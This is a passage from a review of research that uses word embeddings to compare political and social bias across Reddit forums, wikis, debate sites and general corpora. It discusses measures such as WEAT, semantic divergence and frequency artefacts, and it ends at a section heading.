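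### Seeing how a word's use differs

A mistranslation shows that two forums use a word differently, but not how. Enggaard and colleagues developed a way to examine this and applied it to comments on r/Democrats and r/Republican from January 2011 to September 2022.

Enggaard and colleagues started with 1.9 million comments and removed deleted ones, quotations, bots' posts and repeated messages such as appeals to vote. They also excluded anyone who had posted fewer than ten times or had written less than 90% of their comments in one of the two subreddits. This last step removed about half a million comments and many of the users who visit the other side to argue. It left 511,906 comments from r/Democrats and 576,872 from r/Republican. They kept the 5,738 words that occur at least 100 times in each corpus, trained a GloVe model on each corpus, and aligned the two models by Procrustes analysis.

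They then drew what they call a dialectogram for each word of interest. The first step is to subtract the word's vector in one forum from its vector in the other. For "republican", this gives an offset *O* that points from the r/Democrats use of the word to the r/Republican use. The next step is to measure how far every other word *w* lies in that direction, once with its r/Republican vector and once with its r/Democrats vector:

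projection = (*w* · *O*) / |*O*|

All the vectors have length 1, so *w* · *O* is the word's cosine with the r/Republican version of "republican" minus its cosine with the r/Democrats version. This projection is an association score that uses two versions of one word in place of two groups. Plotting the two projections against each other gives the dialectogram.

With the vectors from the earlier example, the offset for "republican" is (0.8, 0.6) − (0.6, −0.8) = (0.2, 1.4), with length 1.41. If the Republican forum's vector for "hopeful" is (0.6, 0.8), its projection onto the offset is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4) / 1.41 = 0.88. The words in the table come from the real dialectogram, but the numbers are invented.

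| Word | Projection, Republican forum | Projection, Democratic forum | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopeful | 0.88 | 0.71 | Both forums: nearer the Republican forum's "republican" |
| filth | −0.71 | −0.48 | Both forums: nearer the Democratic forum's "republican" |
| gop | 0.71 | −0.48 | Each forum: nearer its own "republican" |
| leftist | −0.71 | 0.88 | Each forum: nearer the other's "republican" |

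In the real data, "republican" is associated with words such as "hopeful", "constructive" and "misunderstood" in r/Republican, mostly when members assess their own candidates, and with "filth", "treasonous" and "brainwash" in r/Democrats. "Leftist" falls between these two uses because members of r/Republican write about leftists much as members of r/Democrats write about Republicans.

Translating words between the two forums shows the same symmetry. The r/Democrats vector for "republican" is closest to the r/Republican vector for "democrat", and the r/Republican vector for "republican" is closest to the r/Democrats vector for "democrat". In effect, each forum uses its own party's word to mean "us" and the other party's word to mean "them".

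The dialectograms for politicians also follow this pattern, with insults for the other side and assessments of one's own. The hostility seems stronger than the praise, because the positive words ("pragmatic", "substantive") judge politicians as candidates, while the negative ones ("bastard", "rapist") go well beyond politics. Neither forum admires all its own politicians. On r/Republican, Donald Trump is about neutral and Mitt Romney clearly positive, and on r/Democrats, Nancy Pelosi is neutral and Elizabeth Warren positive. Insults lie near "she" and "her" on r/Republican, and near "he" and "his" on r/Democrats, perhaps because the Democrats have more prominent women.

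For other words, the forums differ more in subject than in hostility. "Juvenile" is associated with violence, arrest and race on r/Republican, and with bail, justice and reform on r/Democrats. "Suppression" is associated mostly with censorship on r/Republican and with gerrymandering on r/Democrats.

Enggaard and colleagues acknowledge that insults near a politician's name could come from people rejecting the insults, although they would then expect "not" to appear in similar positions. Shared names also cause errors. The vectors for "Sarah" and "Sanders" each mix several people, because Sarah Huckabee Sanders shares her first name with Sarah Palin and her surname with Bernie Sanders.

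### Testing the measures on swapped words

Nobody knows exactly how differently two real forums use each word, so Enggaard and colleagues built a test case with known differences. They copied a smaller r/Republican corpus and swapped 600 words in the copy, about 11% of the vocabulary, in pairs of similar frequency and the same part of speech. They swapped each pair in between 10% and 100% of its occurrences. A good measure should rank the words by the share of their occurrences that were swapped. A word swapped more than half the time should also translate to its partner.

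| Model | Rank correlation between cosine distance and amount of swapping | Under 50% swapped: correct translations | Over 50% swapped: correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.92 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| GloVe | 0.91 | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa (a contextual model), averaged over all uses | 0.83 | 99.2% | 0.7% |

The correlations are for the swapped words only. The static models did well, and cosine distance ranked the words better than neighbour overlap did. The contextual model ranked the words reasonably well but almost never detected a complete swap, even after further training on the subreddits' comments. Its average vector for a word probably still depends heavily on its earlier training. However, the test was easier than a real comparison because the two corpora were identical apart from the swaps.

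In practice, cosine distance tended to pick out rare words and words with several meanings. "Settlement" scored high because the forums used its two senses, a legal agreement and an inhabited place, in different proportions. So did "sheet", which could refer to toilet paper or a White House fact sheet.

To find words that the forums use in more distinct ways, Enggaard and colleagues devised a measure called sense separation. For each forum, they list the words that occur near a word such as "republican" more often than chance would predict (those with positive PMI) in that forum but not in the other. They average each list's projections onto the offset and subtract one average from the other. The score is high if the r/Republican and r/Democrats lists for "republican" lie at opposite ends of the offset. It is low for a word like "settlement" if both forums use both senses.

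Cosine distance and sense separation pick out quite different words. The 25 words with the highest cosine distance include "voluntary", "juvenile" and "airline", while the 25 with the highest sense separation include "biden", "gop", "liberal", "she" and "he". Only six words appear in more than one of the top-25 lists for cosine distance, sense separation and frequent mistranslations, and none appears in all three. Which words two forums appear to differ over most therefore depends heavily on the measure. In the swapping test, sense separation performed about as well as cosine distance across the whole vocabulary. It was much worse at ranking the swapped words by how much they had changed (0.47 against 0.91 with GloVe), so it is better suited to finding contested words than to measuring how contested they are.

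### Reddit's two sides from 2008 to 2023

Training one model on text from both sides avoids the need for alignment, as it did for Del Tredici and Fernández. Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich used this approach in *When Words Divide* (August 2026) to follow political language over 15 years. They collected posts and comments from two left-leaning subreddits, r/democrats and r/liberal, and two right-leaning ones, r/conservative and r/republican. They compared the combined text with a non-political corpus to find characteristically political words, and kept 850 after checking the list by hand.

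They then attached a tag to every occurrence of these words, so that "patriot" became patriot_D in left-leaning text and patriot_R in right-leaning text. Word2vec treats these as different words and gives each its own vector. Both vectors belong to the same space because training moves them towards and away from the same ordinary words, such as "flag" or "country". Semantic divergence is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

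Yitzchak and colleagues tuned the settings on SimLex-999 and reached a correlation of 0.42, almost as high as that of the Google News vectors. In a single model trained on the whole corpus, divergence was 0.424 for "radicals", 0.367 for "lockdown" and 0.143 for "wars".

The nearest neighbours help explain these figures. In the right-leaning text, "radicals" is close to "marxists", "leftists", "progressives" and "communists", so the word mostly refers to the left. In the left-leaning text, its neighbours include "reactionaries", "antigovernment", "islamist" and "anarchists", a wider range of extremists. The right-leaning communities discussed lockdowns mainly as government control, with neighbours of "lockdown" including "mandates", "curfews", "draconian" and "restrictions". The left-leaning communities discussed them mainly as a health measure, with neighbours including "distancing", "precautions",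 "omicron" and "hospitalizations".

Some differences arise because each side has a different event in mind. In the master's project behind the paper, Yitzchak's *When Words Divide* (2026), the right-leaning neighbours of "rioters" concern looting and the Black Lives Matter protests, while the left-leaning ones concern the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. "MAGA" lies near things that supporters buy on the right ("beanie", "shirt", "merch") and near descriptions of the supporters on the left ("cult", "zombies", "qanon").

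To measure change over time, Yitzchak and colleagues divided the text into 11 periods, trained a model on each, and applied the Mann–Kendall test to each word's divergence values. The test counts how often the later value is higher across all 55 pairs of periods. A rise is significant at the 0.05 level if the later value is higher in at least 41 pairs. Because the test uses only the order of the values, one extreme period cannot create a trend.

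Divergence rose significantly for 119 words, fell for five, and showed no significant trend for 566. The paper lists another 166 as too rare to test, which brings the total to 856 instead of 850. The master's project lists 160, which gives the correct total. "Lockdown" is probably one of these rare words, since few people discussed lockdowns before 2020.

If nothing had changed, about 17 of the 690 tested words would have shown a significant rise by chance, and about 17 a significant fall. Instead, 119 rose significantly and five fell. That is much too lopsided to be chance, although the words are not independent, because they all come from the same 11 models. According to the abstract of Yitzchak's project, the "vast majority" of testable words diverged significantly, but only 17% of the tested words showed a significant rise.

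Yitzchak and colleagues also grouped the words by meaning into 37 topics, covering 563 words, and averaged divergence within each topic. Divergence trended upwards in 36 topics, significantly so in eight, and did not fall significantly in any.

| Topics with a significant rise | Words in the topic |
|---|---|
| Political ideologies and beliefs | 20 |
| Legal and political status | 18 |
| Violence and defence | 17 |
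| Crime and law enforcement | 17 |
| Social and legal status | 14 |
| Guns and weapons | 12 |
| LGBTQ+ and gender issues | 10 |
| Crime and justice | 10 |

Half of these topics concern crime, violence or weapons. Insults, government titles, and protests and public outrage showed no significant trend. Yitzchak and colleagues conclude that the differences are growing mainly in policy and identity, while words for institutions remained stable. The topic names are fairly loose because a language model chose them. "Social and legal status", for example, includes "eligible", "controlled", "allowed" and "woke".

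The size of the rise is uncertain because the two sides supply very different amounts of text. The right-leaning subreddits supply 78.5 million words and the left-leaning ones 7.6 million, possibly because many Democrats preferred the general forum r/politics. The left-leaning vectors are therefore trained on about a tenth as many examples, and the ordinary words that both sides share get their vectors mostly from right-leaning text. Yitzchak and colleagues say their results hold despite the imbalance, but they do not report a comparison using equal amounts of text.

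Tagging all 850 words at once can also move the two vectors for a word apart even when both sides use it identically. If both sides write "illegal immigrants" equally often, the phrase becomes illegal_R immigrants_R on one side and illegal_D immigrants_D on the other, so each "immigrants" has a different neighbour. This would matter most for words that usually appear beside other political words. Tagging a word only when it is in the middle of the window, and leaving its context untagged, would avoid the problem.

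The text from the left-leaning subreddits also grew, from 221,000 words in 2013 to 1.3 million in 2022. When Enggaard and colleagues tried to follow their two subreddits over time with a different method, periods with more text appeared to show less difference, and they abandoned the attempt. If the same effect applies here, it would have hidden a rise in divergence rather than created one. A useful check would be to label comments as left or right at random in each period and see whether divergence still rises.

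Even if the rise is genuine, it could come from a change in who was posting on these subreddits, since Waller and Anderson found that new users drove Reddit's polarisation in 2016. Yitzchak and colleagues compared subreddits, not individuals, so their results cannot separate the effect of newcomers from that of long-standing members changing how they write.

### A political subspace in a contextual model

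Training a separate model for each community becomes impractical with hundreds of forums, many of them small. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, instead used a single pretrained BERT model and searched its vectors for the part that carries political differences. *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings* (2020) had built a political subspace (a small set of directions within the larger space) from chosen word pairs, using tweets by American politicians. Word pairs that define left and right are much less obvious than those that define gender. Hofmann and colleagues used no word pairs and did not tell the program which forums were left-wing or right-wing.

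One study covered political subreddits from 2013 to 2019, with 108 in the first year and 412 in the last. For each year, the researchers took 1,000 political terms and averaged BERT's vectors for each term in each subreddit. They also built a network linking subreddits that share unusually many users, then trained a model to predict these links from the term vectors. Training rotated the vector space and penalized each dimension the model used, so the model kept only the dimensions that helped predict the links.

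BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, but the program needed only 6 to 19, depending on the year, to predict links almost as well. Its average score was 0.692, compared with 0.698 using all 768, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither score is high, so how a subreddit uses one political term gives only limited information about which other subreddits its members visit.

Hofmann and colleagues projected pairs of opposites onto the subspace to see what it contained. Pairs that express judgements, such as "moral" and "immoral" or "useful" and "useless", were prominent, while pairs such as "north" and "south" or "husband" and "wife" were not. The political differences in these vectors seem to lie largely in how forums evaluate things.

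They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict whether a term's vector came from r/socialism or r/conservatives. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage.

| Vectors | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace (6 to 19 dimensions) | 94.6 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| All 768 dimensions | 88.7 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 83.8 |

After 2016 the subspace became much worse at separating left from right, but the full vectors did not. The two subreddits therefore still used political terms differently, but the differences that matched the pattern of shared users had changed. In the 2019 subspace, Hofmann and colleagues found that vectors from r/The_Donald and r/AntiTrumpAlliance formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that support for Trump had replaced left and right as the main division in political discussion on Reddit. The evidence for this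 new division is weaker than the evidence that the old one had faded from the subspace. It comes from a plot of two forums, although other pro-Trump and anti-Trump forums gave similar results.

Their results are compatible with the rise that Yitzchak and colleagues measured, since two sides can grow further apart while the issue that divides them changes. But the results make it harder to interpret a comparison that gives the same four subreddits the same two labels from 2008 to 2023. A growing gap between r/democrats and r/conservative could reflect disagreement about taxes and abortion, or about one politician.

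## Whether community models score as more biased than general ones

Fewer gender associations were significant in WEAT results for r/TheRedPill than for Google News, even though r/TheRedPill is a hostile forum. Other researchers have run the same tests on several corpora. General models, such as those trained on news or encyclopedia articles, often score as biased as community models or more so, especially on tests of gender roles. Community models score as more hostile on some measures.

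### Debate forums and the wider web

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020), in *Argument from Old Man's View*, ran WEAT on three collections of online debates. The Internet Argument Corpus has about 16,000 debates from several sites. The others have 65,000 from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and 78,000 from debate.org. They trained a GloVe model on each collection and compared the results with GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, so all four models used the same algorithm. They also included Numberbatch, a published model whose makers had tried to remove its bias, as a low-bias reference point.

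The table gives effect sizes, and a positive number means that the association runs in the stereotypical direction.

| Test | Common Crawl | Numberbatch | Internet Argument Corpus | r/ChangeMyView | debate.org |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European-American or African-American names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.44 | 0.32 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.41 |
| Men's or women's names, with career or family | 1.87 | 1.75 | −0.34 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
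| Maths or arts, with male or female words | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.31 | 0.58 |
| Science or arts, with male or female words | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The general model scored highest on every test except the one for science and arts, where the debate.org model scored slightly higher. Two more tests of European-American and African-American names showed the same pattern as the one in the table.

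Across the three debate collections, the European-American names in one test occurred about 55 times as often as the African-American ones. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found that the African-American names shared a sentence with one of the test's pleasant or unpleasant words 19 times in the Internet Argument Corpus, 87 times in r/ChangeMyView and 49 times in debate.org. With so few examples, a name's vector is mostly noise, which tends to pull an effect size towards zero. A low score on these collections therefore doesn't show that debaters are less prejudiced than other people who write on the web.

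The scores also don't follow how often the names appear with pleasant and unpleasant words. In the Internet Argument Corpus, African-American names appeared with pleasant words 5 times and unpleasant words 14 times, while European-American names appeared with pleasant words 1,075 times and unpleasant words 883 times. On debate.org, the pleasant share was almost equal, at 47% for African-American names and 49% for European-American ones. Yet debate.org has the higher WEAT score. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth conclude that the scores must depend largely on other words that appear with both the names and the test words.

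Some of those other words relate to famous people. "Sarah" is on the list of women's names and often appeared beside "Palin" on debate.org, so words such as "president" and "conservative" were among those that appeared most often with the women's names.

Debate.org users can state their sex and ethnicity, so separate models could be trained on different groups' posts. In posts by users who described themselves as black, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were on all three tests, with effect sizes of 0.25, 1.13 and 1.52. In posts by users who described themselves as white, the effect sizes were −0.19, −0.41 and 0.25. Noise and subject matter are more likely explanations for the higher WEAT scores than greater prejudice against African-Americans among black users. The scores for black users' posts varied more between random samples, and people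 who write about racism put names for its victims near unpleasant words.

### Three encyclopedias

Wikis are easier to compare with each other than forums are with news, because they are all encyclopedias. In *Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings*, Knoche, Popović and colleagues (2019) compared Wikipedia with the conservative Conservapedia and the liberal RationalWiki. All three had significant gender biases that matched classical stereotypes, but the biases were less pronounced in RationalWiki, so a declared political slant did not always make a wiki more stereotyped than Wikipedia.

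RationalWiki's weaker biases could come from its politics or from its small size. In 2026 it has a little over 8,000 articles, compared with more than 59,000 on Conservapedia and millions in the English Wikipedia. If it was also by far the smallest in 2019, its vectors were probably the noisiest, and the results from the debate forums show that noise can distort a bias score.

The wikis also differ in how they treat the views they discuss. Former Conservapedia contributors helped found RationalWiki in 2007, and many of its articles satirise beliefs that its editors reject. A satirical article about an opponent of feminism repeats the opponent's vocabulary, and the training program counts those words like any others. Conservapedia bans foul language, so an article there can be hostile to feminism or homosexuality without containing an insult. A test built on lists of career and family words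 does not directly detect the satire or the hostility.

### Stereotype and prejudice in German text

A comparison of German corpora suggests that general text can be more biased in some ways and community text in others. In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos, Hegelich and colleagues (2020) trained one GloVe model on the whole German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main parties. They mapped one model onto the other to compare them in a shared space.

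Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues measured gender bias as a concept's cosine distance from "man" minus its distance from "woman". German complicates this because most words for occupations have a male and a female form. "Lehrer" is a male teacher and "Lehrerin" a female one, and the grammatical ending alone could bring each form closer to one gender. They therefore represented such concepts by pairs of words. They made similar comparisons between Germans and foreigners and between heterosexual and homosexual people.

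The vectors linked women with nursing and secretarial work, and men with the police and military command. Words for Germans were close to "charm", "passion" and "cooperation", while words for foreigners were close to immigration, law and crime. The models associated gay people with hairdressing and art, and heterosexual people with manual trades and science. Homosexuality was also closer to negative words, and heterosexuality to positive ones.

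Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that Wikipedia "contained a stronger bias in terms of stereotypes", while the social media text had more prejudice against groups. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like or do, such as that nurses are women, and prejudice is a good or bad opinion of the group. This fits what people write in each place. Wikipedia contains many biographies, which say what people did for a living, and its rules discourage open insults. People who comment on political parties' pages argue about immigration and say what they think of immigrants.

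Both models were trained with GloVe, so the algorithm does not explain the difference between them. The size and subject of the corpora still could, since party politics is a much narrower topic than an encyclopedia's. A model of German Facebook pages about football might show less prejudice against foreigners, or a different kind. The party text also mixes posts by party staff with replies from supporters and opponents, so the result does not show whose writing the prejudice came from. The same study also built a sentiment classifier from these vectors.

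### Five published models and four measures

Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, compared five models that anyone can download. Two were trained on edited text: the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The other three are GloVe vectors trained on Twitter, Voué and colleagues' 4chan and 8chan model, and a model trained on Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Elsafoury and colleagues expected the 4chan and Urban Dictionary models to be the most biased.

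A quick look at nearest neighbours supports that expectation. In the Google News and Wikipedia models, the five words nearest to "queer" are neutral, such as "lesbian" and "LGBTQ". In each of the other three models, the five nearest words include homophobic slurs.

For gender, Elsafoury and colleagues compared words for women and men against contrasting lists, such as family and career, appearance and intelligence, or negative and positive words, and averaged the results. For race, they compared white people's names with African, Hispanic and Asian names, using lists of occupations linked with each group. They applied WEAT, RNSB, RND and ECT to every model. Each cell in the table gives the gender score first and the race score second.

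| Model | WEAT | RNSB | RND | ECT (lower means more biased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.778 / 0.179 | 0.033 / 0.095 | 0.087 / 0.151 | 0.752 / 0.786 |
| Wikipedia | 0.893 / 0.439 | 0.052 / 0.118 | 0.204 / 0.253 | 0.829 / 0.903 |
| Twitter | 0.407 / 0.275 | 0.041 / 0.122 | 0.127 / 0.179 | 0.935 / 0.898 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.346 / 0.093 | 0.031 / 0.132 | 0.051 / 0.196 | 0.652 / 0.726 |
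| 4chan and 8chan | 0.699 / 0.271 | 0.059 / 0.299 | 1.666 / 2.572 | 0.783 / 0.835 |

For both gender and race, the most biased model is Wikipedia according to WEAT, 4chan and 8chan according to RNSB and RND, and Urban Dictionary according to ECT. On gender, Urban Dictionary is the least biased of the five models by every measure except ECT.

The paper's text does not always match these numbers. It names Google News and Wikipedia as the two most biased models on race according to WEAT, but in the table they are Wikipedia and Twitter. For ECT, it names the 4chan model and Google News, but the table has Urban Dictionary and Google News. The conclusion says that RNSB, RND and ECT all rank the 4chan and Urban Dictionary models highest for both kinds of bias. One of the two does come first on each of those measures, but Urban Dictionary comes last on gender for RNSB and RND. Elsafoury and colleagues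 also call the results inconclusive, which fits the table better.

The 4chan and 8chan model has the highest average rank on both gender and race, at 4.0 each, where 5 is the most biased. Wikipedia is close behind on gender at 3.75. Urban Dictionary is second on race at 3.25 but has the lowest average on gender.

### Why the rankings differ

ECT compares only how words rank by their association with women and with men. Urban Dictionary could therefore score badly on ECT and well on WEAT if the two rankings differ greatly but the differences have little to do with family, careers or the other themes WEAT tests.

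RNSB compares the predicted negativity of individual words, so a gap between "mother" and "she" raises the score as much as an equal gap between "mother" and "father". A high gender score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model treats women and men differently.

The 4chan model's RND scores are about eight times the next highest on gender and ten times the next highest on race, but it ranks third of five on both by WEAT. The length of its vectors may explain the difference. Suppose the centroid for women is (0.6, 0.8), the centroid for men is (1, 0) and the vector for an occupation is (0.8, 0.6). The occupation is 0.28 from the women's centroid and 0.63 from the men's, so it adds −0.35 to the RND total. If every number in the model were ten times larger, it would add −3.5. The cosines would still be 0.96 and 0.80, so WEAT and ECT would not change.

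Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing RND would remove this effect, but Elsafoury and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without that check, the explanation is only a guess. Even if it is right, the 4chan model might still rank first, as it does on RNSB. But scores of 1.666 and 0.204 are not evidence that 4chan is eight times as sexist as Wikipedia.

The WEAT column is similarly ambiguous, because the paper does not specify whether the values are test statistics, which grow with the size of the cosines, or effect sizes, which do not.

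The models differ in more than the source of their text. The Google News vectors come from far more text than the 4chan and 8chan ones and have twice as many dimensions. The Wikipedia and Twitter models use GloVe, the Urban Dictionary model uses fastText, and the other two use word2vec. Elsafoury and colleagues chose these models because other researchers download and build on them. The comparison can help someone choose between the models, but it can't show how much of a score comes from the community that wrote the text.

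Elsafoury and colleagues suggest that some bias is expressed through slurs and some politely, and that the social media models do worse on the first kind. This resembles the German finding about prejudice and stereotypes, and two columns of the table are consistent with it. On gender, both edited-text models rank higher for bias than all three social media models under WEAT. On race, all three social media models rank higher than both edited-text models under RNSB, which is based on negative words.

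Two out of eight rankings is weak support, though. With two models of one kind and three of the other, a random order separates the two kinds perfectly one time in five, so eight random rankings would produce one or two perfect splits on average. The debate forums also don't fit the pattern, because the general model there scored worse on pleasant and unpleasant words as well as on gender roles.

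### General models have their own slant

General models also contain political and social associations, so they are not a neutral reference for community models, although they are often treated as one. Rozado tested seven general models, trained on sources including Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and Common Crawl, and found such associations in all of them. For each pair of groups, such as conservatives and liberals, Rozado again drew a line from one group's words to the other's and checked whether the 3,623 positive and negative words in a standard dictionary tended towards opposite ends.

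In all seven models, conservative people and ideas were associated with negative words, and liberal ones with positive words. Muslims were associated more with negative words than Christians were, and older people more than young people. Working-class and middle-class people were also associated with negative words, and in most of the models, first names popular among African-Americans were too. The results for different models had an average correlation of 0.77. They changed little when Rozado removed a quarter of the words that defined each group, and 16 other dictionaries of positive and negative words gave similar results.

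Words for women were closer to positive words than words for men were on most of the gender axes, although first names were close to neutral in five of the seven models. Tests of career and family words suggest instead that the models disadvantage women. Rozado found 26 papers on gender bias in embeddings in a 2019 search, and none of them considered possible bias against men.

When a researcher reports a community's bias as a difference from a general model, the result also depends on the general model's own bias. Suppose that "conservatives" has a sentiment score of −0.10 in a general model and 0.05 in a model of a right-wing forum. The forum is 0.15 more favourable than the general model, but two thirds of that gap comes from the general model's negative score. A forum that scored exactly zero would still appear to favour conservatives by 0.10.

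The Twitter model was the only one of the seven without an overall gender bias, but it also had the lowest average score on general language tests, 0.36 against 0.47 to 0.58 for the others. Its apparent fairness may therefore be partly due to poor vectors. The same caution applies to Elsafoury and colleagues' comparison, where it also looked relatively free of gender bias on WEAT and ECT.

Wikipedia is a particularly awkward baseline because volunteers write it, as members write a forum. Its rules require a neutral point of view, but about 90% of the contributors who answered a 2018 survey across 12 language editions were men. Only about a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are about women. Career words in a model's Wikipedia training text will therefore appear mostly in articles about men, even if every sentence is accurate and polite.

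The Wikipedia baseline also changes with the date of the articles. According to *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?* (2020), words about art have become more closely associated with women over time. Stereotypical associations for family and science words seem to have weakened since 2006, but no more than the associations of randomly chosen words did. Career words are still more closely associated with men, and the gap has narrowed only in recently written articles. A community could therefore look more or less biased depending on which year's Wikipedia it is compared with.

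Rozado (2024), *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, also found some evidence of a political slant in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. Rozado trained word2vec on all of Wikipedia's articles and measured the cosine similarity between 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and institutions, and a list of positive and negative words. In most categories, left-leaning names were closer to positive words and right-leaning names to negative ones.

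A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also rated the sentiment of sampled passages for the report. It rated mentions of right-leaning American presidents, senators, judges and journalists as somewhat more negative than mentions of left-leaning ones, but its ratings showed no clear difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* calls this suggestive evidence of bias. An article may also contain negative words because it accurately reports a scandal or a lost court case, and the vectors can't distinguish that from unfair treatment. Researchers disagree about the direction of Wikipedia's bias. The report cites a 2012 study, repeated in 2018, that found phrases favoured by Democrats in Congress more often than phrases favoured by Republicans, but it also mentions findings of bias against left-of-centre politicians. The cause matters less when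 Wikipedia is compared with a forum, because a researcher who uses it to judge how r/Conservative talks about Republicans starts from a reference that already leans one way.

Replacing Wikipedia with another general source would not solve the problem. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained embeddings on more than 65 million words of children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television, and found gender stereotypes consistently across these sources. Even Numberbatch, which Spliethöver and Wachsmuth chose as a low reference point, had an effect size of 1.75 for associating men with career and women with family. This was higher than in any of the three debate collections, so using Numberbatch as the unbiased standard for that test would imply that the debate sites had too little gender bias.

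## When a measured difference comes from the method

Two models can give a word different vectors even when the two communities use it in the same way. Training starts from random numbers, each corpus is only a sample of what members might have written, and the scores depend on how common a word is as well as on how people use it. Researchers can check for all of these problems, but most of the studies described so far checked for only some.

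### Rare words look more different

When Enggaard and colleagues compared r/Democrats with r/Republican, the distance between a word's vectors in the two communities tended to be smaller for more common words (rank correlation −0.51). There is no obvious reason for the two parties' supporters to disagree most about rare words, so they suspected that the models caused the pattern.

Chance alone can make two forums appear to use a word differently. Suppose each forum is equally likely to use the word next to "tax" or "vote". If each uses it only twice, one may happen to put it next to "tax" both times, while the other puts it next to each word once. Over many such samples, the cosine distance between the forums' counts averages 0.27. If each forum uses the word 200 times, the average is about 0.005.

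In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested a similar claim from historical linguistics, that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. They sampled 10 million five-word snippets per year from English fiction in Google Books for 1900 to 1999 and compared each word's vectors from one decade to the next. They then shuffled the snippets among the decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century and any real change between decades was removed. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

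Average distances were smaller after shuffling, so the real decades did contain some change in meaning, but the link between change and frequency was mostly an artefact. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a reanalysis, reports that averaging over several aligned models clearly separates the real corpora from the shuffled ones, so part of the link may be genuine.

Enggaard and colleagues tried to remove the effect of word frequency in two ways. Giving rare word pairs the same weight as common ones in GloVe's training eliminated the correlation, but it also raised the share of words mistranslated between the forums from 11% to 67%, which made the vectors nearly useless. Removing the direction in the vector space that varied most with frequency left the correlation in place. Their sense separation measure depends less on frequency (a correlation of 0.16).

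### Frequency in association scores

Frequency also affects scores within a single model. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, shuffled all 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia into random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, so any association with gender had to be false. They did this five times, trained skip-gram and GloVe models on the results, and scored every word against eight words for women and eight for men. (Ferrer and colleagues used the same words for women on Reddit.)

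Common words leaned towards men in both kinds of model, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words leaned towards women. Valentini and colleagues think this happens because the lists of male and female words differ in frequency. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) supports this explanation, because common words tend to have higher cosine similarity to each other even in shuffled text. On a forum where members mention women more often than men, the false lean could go the other way.

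Valentini and colleagues recommend a score based on counts instead:

score(*x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | women's words) / *P*(*x* | men's words) ]

Here *P*(*x* | women's words) is the share of the words near women's words that are *x*. If "casual" makes up 0.2% of the words near women's words and 0.1% of those near men's, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. On shuffled text, the score did not vary clearly with word frequency, though it leaned slightly towards men at all frequencies. The score's main limitation is that it counts only direct pairings, so it misses associations that run through synonyms. Researchers still use shuffled text as a baseline, as in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026), because it keeps the word frequencies and training settings of the original.

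A group can also look disliked because its names are rare in the corpus, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022). They ran WEAT on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to measure how closely Black and white people's names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. To get usable vectors for small areas, they trained one word2vec model on tweets from everywhere, then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from each area. They compared the scores with surveys, tests of implicit bias and housing segregation data.

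The table shows how strongly an area's WEAT score predicted each outcome, in standard deviations, with different statistical controls. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Income, education, region etc. | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
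| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names in tweets | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Every association was significant under the usual controls, but none was after controlling for the frequency of Black names. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare words tend to be near negative words in the embedding. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so those places get a high anti-Black score regardless of what their residents think. The evidence for this explanation is weakest for segregation, where the coefficient is the same under all three sets of controls and only its significance changes.

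Rare names can push the score up, or towards zero if their vectors are mostly noise, as they probably were for the African-American names on the debate sites. The simplest precaution is to count how often each name occurs on the forum and choose lists with similar totals.

### Training on the same forum again

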